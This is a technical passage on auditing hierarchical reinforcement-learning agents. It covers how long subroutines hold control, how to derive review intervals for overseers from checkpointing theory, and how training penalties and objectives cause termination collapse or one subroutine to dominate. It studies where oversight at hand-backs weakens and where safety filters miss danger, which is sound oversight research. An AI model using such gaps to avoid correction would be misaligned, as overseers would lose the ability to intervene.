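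An audit should report the average holding time, its upper quantiles and the longest run. If a subroutine has a fixed probability β = 0.02 of ending at each step, half of all runs end within 35 steps, 95% within 149 and 99% within 228. The longest run depends on how many runs the auditor watched, and is typically about 370 steps in a sample of 1,000 runs and about 485 in a sample of 10,000. It is close to meaningless without the sample size, and it is never a guaranteed maximum. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 exceeds a given limit, an auditor needs to observe about 3,000 independent runs that all stay within it.

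Like the hand-back counts, these figures should be separate for each level. They should also be separate for each subroutine, because a pooled distribution can hide a rarely used one that holds control for 500 steps.

### Deriving a limit

The research on hierarchical agents covered here doesn't derive an oversight limit on how long a subroutine can hold control, but engineers have worked for decades on the closely related problem of how often a long computation should save its state. After a crash, only the work done since the last save, or checkpoint, is lost. The interval between checkpoints has to balance the time spent saving against the work lost in each crash.

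*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation of J. W. Young's 1974 formula, the standard answer to how often a system should save a checkpoint. If crashes are T_f apart on average and a save takes T_s, the interval that loses the least time is √(2T_fT_s). For a system that crashes once an hour, this is about 1.4 minutes if a save takes one second and about 7.7 minutes if it takes 30 seconds.

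The same reasoning applies to oversight, though this is an inference. Suppose an overseer reviews the agent every c steps and corrects any fault found. Let r be the loss from each review, λ the probability that a fault begins at a given step, and L the loss for each step a fault continues.

- Reviews cost r/c per step.
- A fault begins, on average, halfway between two reviews. It continues for about c/2 steps and costs Lc/2. Since faults begin at rate λ, they cost λLc/2 per step.

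The total cost per step is

r/c + λLc/2

Its derivative with respect to c is −r/c² + λL/2, which is zero at

c = √(2r/(λL))

A crash destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, while an agent's fault does damage until the next review. Both periods last half an interval on average, so the formula has the same form in both cases.

In an example with invented figures, suppose a review has an overhead of 1 unit, a fault begins once in 1,000 steps, and each uncorrected step loses 5 units. Then c = √(2/0.005) = 20, and reviews and faults each account for 0.05 units of loss per step. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) describes the same balance for computers, where waste is lowest when the overhead of saving checkpoints equals the part of the expected loss that grows with the interval between them.

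At ten steps per second, 20 steps is two seconds, and only an automated monitor could realistically check that often. If a human review cost 100 times as much, the best interval would be ten times as long, or 20 seconds.

The total cost is fairly insensitive to the choice of c. Reviewing every 10 or every 40 steps instead of every 20 raises it from 0.10 to 0.125. Because of the square root, an estimate of λ that is wrong by a factor of four shifts c by a factor of two and raises the cost by 25%. This matters because λ is usually uncertain. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) warns that the failure rate may be hard to estimate even for a specific computer system. I expect it to be harder for a learned agent, whose faults are less obvious than crashes.

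If reviews happen only at hand-backs, the waiting-time formula has to replace c/2. In the earlier comparison, both agents average 10 steps per run, so reviews add 0.1 to each agent's loss per step. With the same invented λ and L, faults add 0.03 per step for the agent with equal runs and 0.21 for the agent with uneven ones. The limit should apply to every run because an average of 10 steps can hide a large loss from faults.

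An agent with β fixed at 0.02 would exceed a 20-step limit in two-thirds of its runs. The developer could add a timer that ends any subroutine after 20 steps, but this may stop the agent in an unsafe state, a problem discussed in a later section. A cancellation check every 20 steps, like the one suggested for the warehouse robot, would be gentler.

### When the formula needs changing

The derivation assumes that a review catches every fault. Suppose instead that each review catches a given fault with probability one half, independently of earlier reviews. On average, the fault then lasts one extra interval, for a total of c/2 + c = 3c/2 steps. The best interval becomes √(2r/(3λL)), or about 11.5 steps instead of 20. The independence assumption is optimistic. If half of all faults are of a type the overseer cannot recognize, the overseer will miss them at every review, and shortening the interval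 will not help catch them.

The best c also depends on when faults occur within the interval. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) gives the average time from the last checkpoint to a fault as half an interval, whatever the distribution of faults. This is reasonable for hardware, where faults don't depend on the checkpoint schedule. An agent's faults may well follow its schedule, because a bad choice by the upper level takes effect as soon as the new subroutine starts. If reviews coincide with those choices and the overseer can't see the mistake yet, the fault lasts for nearly the whole interval. The best c is then √(r/(λL)), or about 14 steps in the illustration.

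Some faults take time to become visible, and papers on checkpointing disagree about how this delay affects the best interval. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Young's formula remains a valid approximation whatever the delay in detecting errors. Saxena and colleagues find that when the delay is longer than the usual best interval, the interval should be slightly longer than the delay. Their expression rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so the delay adds no loss once the interval exceeds it, and this rounding probably explains much of their result. For an overseer, a fault that stays invisible for 50 steps lasts about 50 + c/2 steps. Changing the review interval c does not affect the loss from those 50 steps, but better detection would reduce it.

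The overhead and the fault rate may also change during a task. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) considers programs that divide their work into tasks and schedule them while running. Constant checkpoint overhead and intervals describe these programs poorly, and the paper leaves open whether Young's formula is accurate for them. Hierarchical agents are similar. The fault rate when driving through a crowded aisle is very different from the rate when waiting at a charger, so it makes sense to calculate a separate limit for each subroutine.

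Finally, the formula assumes that damage grows steadily and that a correction stops it, but some damage is sudden and permanent. If a robot can reach a staircase 12 steps after a wrong turn, a 20-step interval is too long, even if it works best on average. The limit must then be the shortest time to irreversible harm minus the time the overseer needs to notice the fault and stop the robot. If that takes 3 steps, the robot can go at most 9 steps between reviews.

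## Predicting whether learned stopping rules will collapse

Measured holding times go out of date if the developer trains the agent further. An auditor who can read the training code can often predict whether holding times will lengthen or shorten, because the update to a learned termination function β depends on the sign of one number, the option advantage.

The stopping rule can fail in two opposite ways. In termination collapse, β drifts towards 1 until subroutines hand back control after every step. In single-subroutine dominance, one subroutine runs for nearly the whole task. Klissarov and colleagues describe both as known problems of option-critic methods and list how to solve them in general as an open research question.

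### How reward changes the stopping rule

Suppose subroutine o is running when the agent arrives in state s′. With probability 1 − β it continues, which is worth Q(s′, o). With probability β it hands back and the upper level chooses afresh, which is worth V(s′). The expected value on arrival is

U(o, s′) = (1 − β)Q(s′, o) + βV(s′)

Since the option advantage A is Q − V, this is the same as

U(o, s′) = Q(s′, o) − βA(s′, o)

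Raising β by a small amount therefore changes U by −A times that amount. If A is positive, a lower β brings more reward, so training lowers β. If A is negative, training raises β.

Changing β in one state also affects what happens later in the episode. Bacon and colleagues proved that the gradient of the total expected reward is nevertheless a sum of terms of this kind:

−Σ μ(s′, o) · ∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ · A(s′, o)

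Here ϑ stands for the adjustable parameters of the termination function. The weight μ measures how often the agent arrives in s′ with o running, giving later arrivals less weight. If the agent stores a separate β for each state, learning changes β only in the states it visits. In a neural network the states share parameters, so what the agent learns in a busy corridor can also change β in a room it has rarely entered.

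The same test works on some newer systems. *HiPER* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, reverses the sign of the difference, so a positive number favours switching to a new subgoal.

### Two meanings of "choosing afresh"

The sign of A depends on how the code calculates V. Suppose three subroutines have values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 in some state. If V is the highest of these, it is 1.0. If V is the average under an upper level that picks the best subroutine 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random among all three, it is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

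| Value of the subroutine | Advantage if V is the maximum (1.0) | Advantage if V is the average (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | +0.01 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.19 |

With the maximum, no advantage can be positive, so training never lowers β. With the average, training lowers β for the best subroutine, which then runs longer, and raises it for the other two.

Published versions of option-critic define V differently. Bacon and colleagues describe V as the expected value over all options, but their pseudocode uses the maximum when it trains the value estimates. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, define V as the value of the best option. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, define it as the average. An auditor should therefore check the line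 of code that computes V.

The best subroutine's advantage also depends on how often the upper level explores. If the upper level picks at random with probability ε, this advantage under the average is ε times the difference between the best subroutine's value and the plain mean of all the values. In the example this is 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.9) = 0.01. Johnson and Weitzenfeld reduce ε from 1 to 0 during training. In an agent that combined such a schedule with the average, the best subroutine's positive advantage would shrink to zero, and the two definitions of V would end up the same.

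### Why subroutines shrink to single steps

Liu and Jing (2026) use the maximum in *When Do Options Help?*, a separate paper from the one on execution modes, and trace the collapse to it. β rises whenever the running subroutine isn't the best one, and stays where it is when the subroutine is the best, because its advantage is then 0. Most subroutines are second best in a given state at some point in training, and the update cannot undo the increases from those periods.

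Subroutines can also start close to collapse. Bacon and colleagues initialized all weights to zero in their Four Rooms experiments, which makes β equal to 0.5 everywhere. A subroutine therefore runs for two steps on average before any training.

The speed of the drift depends on the size of the advantage. Liu and Jing give 0.25 as the original learning rate for β. At that rate, a constant advantage of −0.1 would raise β from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 530 visits to a state, and to 0.99 in about 4,300. Advantages in Four Rooms can be much smaller. With a discount factor of 0.99, a two-step detour when the goal is ten steps away lowers the return by only about 0.018, and β would need about 3,000 visits to reach 0.9. A thousand episodes of 30 steps give each of the 104 cells fewer than 300 visits on average, split among all the subroutines.

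This may explain why early results looked better than later ones. *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) maps option-critic's stopping probabilities after 1,000 episodes, when the highest values were still around the doorways. The stopping rule may still have been changing at that point, so an auditor should compare the probabilities at several checkpoints.

Ammoura and colleagues trained option-critic agents with four options (learned subroutines) in Four Rooms. After 5,000 episodes, the options ran for an average of 1.46 steps. On Atari games, Harb and colleagues found that the average stopping probability quickly rose to 100% unless they added a penalty for handing back control.

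Errors in the value estimates also promote collapse. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, attribute the collapse partly to this noise, because another subroutine can look better by chance. Suppose three subroutines each have a true value of 1.0, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 at every visit. The highest estimate is then 1.042 on average. If V is the highest estimate, the running subroutine has an average advantage of −0.042, although no other subroutine is better. With eight subroutines, the average advantage is −0.071.

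Using the average for V would hardly help. With 10% exploration and three equal subroutines, the noise still produces an average advantage of −0.038, nearly four times the size of the +0.01 that favoured the best subroutine in the earlier example. Agents whose subroutines have become similar are most at risk, because the real differences between the subroutines are smaller than the errors.

Bacon and colleagues expected options to get shorter, since an agent that chooses single actions can in theory solve any Markov decision process. The agent therefore loses no reward by using short options, unless something else in the objective favours long ones.

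### Why one subroutine takes over

If V is the average and the estimates are accurate enough, the best subroutine in a state runs longer and the others become more likely to stop. If the same subroutine is best in most states, it can end up running the whole task.

Kamat and Precup describe how training reinforces collapse. Under call-and-return, only one subroutine runs at a time. The stopping rule quickly suppresses a subroutine that looks worse, before the agent has explored it properly. The favoured subroutine then gets most of the practice, which widens its lead. On simulated robots with two subroutines, option-critic soon used one for most steps.

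An error in the value estimates may end the dominant subroutine's run and switch control to the neglected, undertrained one. Kamat and Precup say this can be catastrophic in tasks that require balance, and they attribute a drop in performance on a simulated two-legged walker to it.

Their remedy trains the stopping rule without reward. They score each state by measuring how differently the subroutines would act there, subtracting the average over recently visited states, and dividing by the standard deviation. Training raises β where the score is positive and lowers it where the score is negative. Because the scores average zero, they can't raise β in every state.

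With this rule and a reward bonus for diversity, both subroutines stayed in use. In a T-shaped maze, subroutines handed back control in the corridor, where the agent could still go to either goal, and a single subroutine then took it the rest of the way. In a simulated one-legged hopper, subroutines handed back control in mid-air, just before the hopper began to descend. The agents learned more slowly at first because they had two subroutines to train, but they beat option-critic on most of the robot tasks.

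An overseer would probably find these hand-backs more useful than most, because they occur where the choice of subroutine most affects what the agent does. But the score measures only differences in behaviour, so if every subroutine would drive the robot towards the same staircase, the score is low and training discourages a hand-back there.

Both failures can occur in the same agent. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained option-critic agents on images of Four Rooms, with a goal that moved every 20 episodes. Even with a penalty for stopping, the learned stopping probability β tended to settle at 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, depending on the subroutine.

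Johnson and Weitzenfeld also show an agent in which one subroutine never stops, although they define V as the maximum. With this definition, the advantage can't push β down, so the likely cause is a term in their update that discourages stopping. An auditor who finds dominance in an agent that defines V this way should first look for such a term.

### When the learned rule changes nothing

Liu and Jing analysed the rule that the gradient is heading for if V is the maximum:

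- If Q(s, o) > V(s), continue.
- Otherwise, stop.

This rule provably makes the agent hand back control at every step when the upper level and the stopping test use the same value estimates and the upper level always picks the subroutine with the highest estimate. No subroutine can be worth more than the maximum, so the test stops even the best one. The agent therefore takes the same actions and earns the same rewards as one with β fixed at 1.

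The proof depends on stopping at ties. The best subroutine's value equals V, so Liu and Jing's rule stops it. The 1999 interruption rule continues at ties, so the best subroutine would keep control until another one had a higher value.

The agent would nearly always take the same actions with ">" as with "≥", because after a hand-back the upper level would pick the same subroutine again. Only an exact tie between two subroutines could change its actions. But the choice, though it may look minor to a developer, could determine whether an overseer who can act only at hand-backs gets a chance to intervene at every step or goes hundreds of steps without one.

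The gradient is zero at a tie, so it doesn't push the stopping probability either way. An agent that draws its stops at random from a learned β follows neither convention exactly, because its best subroutine stops with the probability set by earlier training.

### When the learned rule blocks exploration

The upper level and the stopping test may also use different value estimates. Many agents add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried choices to encourage exploration. If the upper level includes the bonus but the stopping test doesn't, the upper level may favour a new subroutine while the test keeps the old one running.

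Liu and Jing constructed a case where this fails badly, with one state and two subroutines that each have two actions. The good subroutine gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, whichever action it takes. The poor one always gives a reward of 0.5.

1. The agent tries all four actions once, finishing with the poor subroutine. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good subroutine pay 0, so its estimated value is 0.
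2. The exploration bonus soon leads the upper level to favour the good subroutine.
3. The stopping test ignores the bonus. It compares 0.5 with 0, and the poor subroutine continues.
4. The good subroutine never runs again, so its estimate never improves.

Applying the paper's formulas to this unlucky start shows that the poor subroutine hands back control at steps 5 and 6, and the upper level picks it again both times. From step 7 on, it never hands back, so the same rule that led to a hand-back at every step in the previous case produces complete dominance here.

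Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with always making the best choice. Averaged over lucky and unlucky starts, the learned rule's regret after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64, so it grows in proportion to time. For an agent that stops after every step, regret is at most 64 ln T + 2.1. After a million steps, the learned rule's regret is at least about 15,600, while that of the agent that stops after every step is at most about 890.

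This result is a worst case. If the good subroutine always gives a reward of 1 and the poor one always gives 0, the learned rule does better because it avoids rechecking the poor one. The result also doesn't contradict the guarantee for the 1999 interruption rule, because that guarantee assumes correct values and a fixed upper level. But it shows that a stopping rule trained on reward isn't guaranteed to correct a bad choice.

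### What learned stopping adds in practice

Liu and Jing also compared learned stopping with a forced stop after every step in Four Rooms. They used five settings with different kinds of random disturbance and 350 training runs for each condition, and counted the steps to the goal in the last 100 of 1,000 training episodes:

| Number of options | Steps with learned stopping, compared with a forced stop at every step |
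|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6% to 23.8% fewer |
| 4 | Within 5% either way |
| 8 | 11.1% to 37.0% more |

The direction was the same in all five settings with two subroutines, and again with eight. Liu and Jing's explanation is that an upper level with eight subroutines has more to explore, so a rule that blocks exploration does more harm. This fits their theory, although these agents explored by choosing at random 10% of the time rather than with the bonus used in the proof. In two continuous versions of the task with neural networks, the results had no consistent direction and wide margins of error.

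Bacon and colleagues had presented option-critic as a way to learn useful long-running behaviours, and agents in Four Rooms do learn faster with more options. If long runs were responsible, forcing a stop at every step should remove the gain. Liu and Jing tested this with a reward of −1 per step, freezing the trained agents and calculating their expected number of steps exactly, with a limit of 1,000:

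| Number of options | Learned stopping | Forced stop at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 963 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 |

The gain survived almost unchanged. None of the four differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Liu and Jing trace the gain to a fault inside the options, which they call policy necrosis. In the original settings, an internal policy commits to the first action that looks good in a state and then almost stops trying others. In the setting they examined most closely, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options the agent had. But the additional options served as spares, so the share of states where every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 3.9% with eight. When Liu and Jing made the internal policy explore during training, an agent with one option needed only 36.5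 steps.

In the same data, the upper level with eight options picked a stuck option in 42.7% of states even though a working one was available. An overseer who knew which options were stuck could correct those choices at a hand-back. In another 3.9% of states, every available option was stuck, so the overseer would have to control the agent's actions directly.

### What each failure means for an overseer

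Termination collapse gives an overseer the most opportunities to intervene, but the hand-backs no longer mark the end of anything, so the overseer can't tell which are worth reviewing. With the invented figures used earlier, reviewing a collapsed agent at every hand-back rather than every 20 steps would raise the loss per step from 0.10 to about 1.00. The overseer could instead review every twentieth hand-back.

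Collapse also weakens safeguards that evaluate a subroutine over its whole run, such as Ascari and colleagues' filter. If every run lasts one step, the filter checks only one step ahead and could approve a long series of steps that are each fairly safe but dangerous together.

Dominance is worse for an overseer who depends on hand-backs, because the dominant subroutine almost never hands control back. An outside override solves only part of the problem. If it stops the dominant subroutine and lets the upper level choose another, the replacement will have had little practice, so the intervention might make a robot less safe.

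Task success won't reveal either failure. Ammoura and colleagues compared ordinary option-critic with several variants, including one with a penalty that falls as a subroutine's run gets longer. All of them reached the goal in every test episode, but their logs looked very different:

| Average per episode | Option-critic | Variant with the duration-based penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the goal | 26.6 | 68.7 |
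| Hand-backs | 17.1 | 1.55 |
| Switches to a different subroutine | 7.4 | 1.02 |
| Steps per run of a subroutine | 1.46 | 27.3 |

The first agent is close to collapse, and after more than half of its hand-backs it chose the same subroutine again. The second is much closer to dominance, with one or two hand-backs in a journey of almost 70 steps.

An auditor can look for these signs in a log:

| What to check | Termination collapse | Single-subroutine dominance |
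|---|---|---|
| Holding times | Nearly all one or two steps | One subroutine's runs last almost the whole episode |
| Hand-backs per episode | Almost as many as there are steps | None, or very few |
| What ends most runs | The termination function | The end of the episode, for the dominant subroutine |
| β in the states visited | Near 1, or rising between checkpoints | Near 0 for one subroutine |
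| Where hand-backs occur | Everywhere | Almost nowhere |

Each subroutine's share of the steps, which Kamat and Precup plot as "option activity", is also worth recording. But like the coloured Atari paths described earlier, it doesn't show whether a subroutine ran without a break or was chosen several times in a row, so an auditor should read it alongside the hand-back count.

Some agents pass all these checks and still give an overseer little real choice. Kamat and Precup note that several subroutines can learn almost the same behaviour. The log would then show moderate holding times and regular switches, but replacing one subroutine with another would barely change what the agent did. To detect this, an auditor can run each subroutine from the same state and compare the actions the agent takes.

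## Checking penalties and objectives that keep subroutines running

Developers usually counter termination collapse by changing the training objective. Some subtract a penalty from the reward each time a subroutine hands back control. Others train the stopping rule β to end subroutines in predictable or distinctive places, regardless of the reward. Either change also affects when and where an overseer who acts at hand-backs can correct the agent, so an auditor should look for such changes in the training code and work out how they affect β.

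### Charging for each hand-back

The best-known remedy is the deliberation cost η, a penalty applied in training whenever a subroutine hands back control. Harb and colleagues justify it by the computing time that each choice takes. Klissarov and colleagues note that this could include a chain of reasoning in a language model. Harb and colleagues apply no penalty to the steps inside a subroutine, so a subroutine that stops after every step incurs a penalty of η per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, one that continues with probability 0.98 at each step incurs only about 0.03η per step.

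The effect on β follows from the value on arrival in a state, which was Q − βA without a penalty. The agent now also pays η with probability β, so the value becomes

U(o, s′) = Q(s′, o) − β(A(s′, o) + η)

Raising β by a small amount changes U by −(A + η) times that amount, so training lowers β whenever A + η is positive. Training can therefore lower β even when the running subroutine isn't the best one, as long as it is less than η worse than choosing afresh.

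Suppose the running subroutine is worth 0.900 and choosing afresh is worth 0.912. The option advantage A is then −0.012, and with η = 0.02, A + η is +0.008. Training therefore makes the subroutine more likely to continue, even though the agent estimates that another choice is better.

| Option advantage A | β without a penalty | β with η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.010 | Falls | Falls |
| 0 | No change | Falls |
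| −0.012 | Rises | Falls |
| −0.030 | Rises | Rises |

How long a detour the agent will tolerate depends on its distance from the goal. In the earlier Four Rooms example, a two-step detour ten steps from the goal lowers the value by 0.018, so η = 0.02 trains the agent to tolerate it. A three-step detour lowers it by 0.027, so training still raises β. A hundred steps from the goal, rewards are so heavily discounted that the agent learns to tolerate detours of up to five steps.

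Harb and colleagues suggest that the margin can also allow for errors in the value estimates. In the earlier example of three equally good subroutines with noisy estimates, the running one had an average advantage of −0.042. A penalty of 0.02 would not stop that drift, but one of 0.05 would. With the larger penalty, the agent would also ignore real differences of up to 0.05.

The penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the agent's value estimates, so an auditor can't judge η = 0.02 from the configuration file alone. That penalty is large if advantages are typically 0.01 and negligible if they are typically 5. If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten and leaves η unchanged, the penalty becomes a tenth as strong relative to the rewards.

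### What the penalty did on Atari

Harb and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with the penalty η set from 0 to 0.03 in steps of 0.005. The average stopping probability approached 100% without the penalty and fell quickly as η rose. The size of the drop varied between games because their returns differ.

They tested two versions of the penalty. In one, it changes only the update to β, and the agent learns its values from the original reward. These were some of the final scores:

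| η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate penalty helped in all four games, and a larger one reduced the gain. In the other version, the agent's values include all future penalties, which also encourages the upper level to choose subroutines that lead to few later hand-backs. The results were erratic. In Asterix, the score was 700 with η = 0.01 and 8,700 with η = 0.025, and in Hero it was 0 with η = 0.005. Each figure is a single score with no measure of spread, so the best value of η in any one game may depend heavily on chance.

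Harb and colleagues looked at where subroutines handed back control in Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. With the penalty, subroutines ran for long stretches and stopped only at certain intersections. These would be useful places for an overseer to intervene, because the agent can change direction there. But the evidence is a picture of one agent's path. An enemy can also appear between intersections, where this agent rarely handed back control.

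### How sensitive holding times are to η

The penalty moves the threshold at which β changes direction, but training still pushes β towards 0 on one side and towards 1 on the other. If no subroutine ever trails the alternatives by more than η, β falls in every state the agent visits, and the penalty meant to prevent collapse causes single-subroutine dominance instead. This may be why Harutyunyan and colleagues found that penalized subroutines tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere. They describe the method as highly sensitive to η.

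Liu and Jing call the deliberation cost a stopgap because it keeps the termination probability β from drifting to 1 but doesn't remove the cause of the drift. They prove that learned stopping adds nothing when the stopping rule is trained on reward alone, and leave open whether a rule trained with a penalty can be shown to help.

A recent use of the penalty inside a language model shows how steeply holding times can respond. Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, worked with gpt-oss-20b, a model that sends each token through a few of the many small networks, called experts, in each layer. The model normally changes experts at almost every token, which is slow if they don't all fit in fast memory. Shen and Henderson treated a set of 16 permitted experts as an option and trained a controller, with a deliberation cost, to decide when to replace the set.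 On a mathematics test, the results were:

| | Tokens at which the set changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 71.5% |
| η = 0.02 | 4.1% | 64.0% |
| η = 0.03 | 1.3% | 58.5% |
| η = 0.04 | 1.2% | 55.0% |

Raising η from 0.02 to 0.03 roughly tripled the time between expert changes, from about 24 tokens to about 77. Each setting had one training run, and the accuracy figures have margins of about seven points. No overseer acts when the experts change, so the experiment doesn't measure correction. But an auditor of any penalized agent should expect a small change in η to invalidate earlier measurements of holding time.

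### Training for predictable end states

Harutyunyan and colleagues removed reward from the stopping rule altogether. Their method, the Termination Critic, trains each subroutine to end in as few different places as possible. It measures this by the entropy of the end state:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the subroutine ends in state x, taken over all the states where it may start. A subroutine that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0 bits. One that is equally likely to end in any of four cells has 2 bits, and one equally likely to end in any of the 104 cells of Four Rooms has 6.7.

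Training works roughly as follows:

1. The agent runs a subroutine until it hands back control and records the states along the way.
2. A learned model estimates how often the subroutine ends in each of those states.
3. If a state on the path is a more common end point than the one where this run stopped, training raises β there. If it is a less common one, training lowers β.

Another term in the update corrects for the starting state, because an end point that is common overall may be unlikely from a particular start. In a three-state test environment, the two terms worked better together than either did alone.

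Any single end state minimizes the entropy, so the objective doesn't determine which one the subroutine learns. In the test environment, the method settled on the most frequently visited state, as long as β at that state didn't start too low. Visit frequency is a poor guide to where an overseer would want control back. A robot may pass a spot just after a fork in the corridor as often as one just before it, but the overseer can choose the branch only if the robot hands back control before the fork.

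A subroutine that never ends gets the best possible score under this objective, because all its end-state probabilities are zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues assume that every subroutine eventually stops. They didn't see this failure in their experiments, but they say that preventing it in general is an open problem. An auditor should therefore check holding times even when the reported entropy is excellent.

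In the image-based Four Rooms task with a moving goal, only the upper level could see the goal. Subroutines trained with the Termination Critic handed control back mainly in small regions, though not always in a single one. These agents learned faster than option-critic agents with a deliberation cost.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested whether predictable subroutines help planning. They built sets of four subroutines with different end points, added the primitive actions, and ran ten rounds of a standard planning algorithm for every possible goal. Plans generally improved faster when end points were more predictable.

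These results need replication. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020) left the Termination Critic out of their comparisons in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options* because they could not reliably reproduce its published results with their own code.

### Training for distinct end states

The Termination Critic scores each subroutine separately. Four subroutines that all end in the same doorway would get a perfect score, yet an overseer who replaced one with another there might change very little. Kanagawa and Kaneko's InfoMax objective rewards subroutines for ending in different places. For a given starting state, it is

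I = H(end state) − H(end state, given the subroutine)

The difference is large when end states vary a lot overall but are easy to predict once the subroutine is known. For four equally likely subroutines, it is 2 bits if each always ends in a different doorway and 0 if they all end in the same one.

A classifier learns to predict which subroutine ran, given the run's start and end states. Suppose a run ended in a doorway, where the classifier gives the correct subroutine a probability of 0.9. If the run had ended in the middle of the room, the probability would have been 0.4, so training lowers β there. Kanagawa and Kaneko also added a bonus that keeps β from settling at exactly 0 or 1.

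In a Four Rooms grid with two nearby goals worth 1 and a distant goal worth 2, InfoMax agents found the distant goal in most of ten trials. Ordinary option-critic agents found it occasionally, and agents without subroutines never did. In the best InfoMax agent, one subroutine ended mainly in the right-hand rooms and another in the left-hand rooms. In the best ordinary option-critic agent, three subroutines ended in overlapping regions and the fourth had no region where it stopped.

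The benefit was less clear when goals moved. In a simulated billiards task, InfoMax agents adapted to every change, but so did option-critic agents that had the usual stopping objective and all of Kanagawa and Kaneko's other improvements. Those improvements may therefore explain much of the adaptation.

### Predictable hand-backs or frequent ones

When a subroutine's end point is predictable, an auditor can visit it in advance, check that the robot can stop there safely, and establish what the overseer could usefully change. The auditor can also treat a hand-back anywhere else as a warning sign.

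But an overseer can know where a subroutine will stop without knowing when. Suppose one subroutine takes 60 steps to cross a hall and always stops at the far door. Its end-state entropy is 0, and an overseer who decides to intervene at a random moment waits 30.5 steps on average, by the waiting-time formula. Another subroutine stops with probability 0.1 at every step. It can end anywhere in the hall, but the average wait is only 10 steps.

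If a wrong turn can lead to a staircase in 12 steps, the predictable subroutine is more dangerous for an overseer who must wait for it to hand back control. The time limit therefore has to come first. Once every run stays within that limit, predictable and distinct end points make each hand-back more useful.

A developer can keep the subroutine's predictable end point and add a separate check that reads the overseer's orders every few steps, like the warehouse robot's cancellation check. An auditor should be wary of a developer who offers predictable end points as a substitute for such a check.

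### A penalty that changes with duration

Some methods keep the deliberation cost but adjust it automatically, so that the developer doesn't have to tune η. Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, proposed

η = 1/(1 + n)

The paper describes n as the time spent in the current subroutine, so the penalty should fall as a run gets longer. In the pseudocode, however, n changes only at hand-backs. It is meant to rise by one if the agent is still using the same subroutine and return to zero if the subroutine has changed. A run of 500 steps without a hand-back therefore leaves the penalty unchanged.

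The penalty η starts at 1, which is large for Four Rooms. The only reward is 1 at the goal, so all values lie between 0 and 1, and A can't be below −1. While η is 1, training therefore never raises β, however bad the running subroutine is. The penalty reaches 0.02 only when n is 49. If a subroutine rarely hands back control, the penalty has few chances to fall, which pushes β down further.

Leal and colleagues warn that the agent may come to depend too much on one option, and they suggest smoothing the changes in n. In their experiments, the method beat ordinary option-critic on four control tasks, and the average reward for a simulated four-legged robot rose from 681 to 1,287. It also recovered faster than ordinary option-critic when the goal moved in Four Rooms.

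The pseudocode adds the update to β where the formula subtracts it. Taken literally, the pseudocode would raise β and shorten subroutine runs. The agents switched less often in the experiments, so the plus sign is probably a misprint, but it is a good reason for an auditor to check the sign in the code used for the experiments.

### A penalty based on the next-best choice

Ammoura and colleagues argue that an agent should persist only while its current subroutine is clearly the best available. Their method sets the penalty to the value the agent would lose by taking the best alternative:

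C(s, o) = max(0, Q(s, o) − the highest Q of any other subroutine)

Training lowers β when C + γA is positive. In the earlier example, the running subroutine was worth 0.900 and choosing again was worth 0.912. If the 0.912 comes from a better subroutine, C is 0 and β rises. A fixed penalty of 0.02 would have lowered β instead. If the running subroutine is the best one and leads by 0.05, C is 0.05 and β falls.

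A network learns to predict C by matching this formula. Ammoura and colleagues show that reward alone can't train the network, because the penalty only ever reduces the agent's return, so the agent would learn to set the penalty to zero.

Their full comparison in Four Rooms covers five agents, with ten training runs each. These are averages per episode, except for the holding time, which is the average number of steps per run of a subroutine:

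| | Steps to the goal | Hand-backs | Switches | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option-critic, no penalty | 26.56 | 17.11 | 7.41 | 1.46 |
| Fixed penalty, η = 0.005 | 32.99 | 18.45 | 10.30 | 1.73 |
| Fixed penalty, η = 0.01 | 30.23 | 11.47 | 5.15 | 2.33 |
| Duration-based penalty | 68.67 | 1.55 | 1.02 | 27.28 |
| Next-best-choice penalty | 19.11 | 6.72 | 4.95 | 2.99 |

The new method's agents took the shortest routes and still handed back control about once every three steps. After about 74% of these hand-backs, they switched to a different subroutine rather than choosing the same one again, compared with 43% for the unpenalized agents.

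An auditor should compare hand-backs per step rather than per episode. The agents with η = 0.005 had more hand-backs per episode than the unpenalized ones, but only because they took longer to reach the goal.

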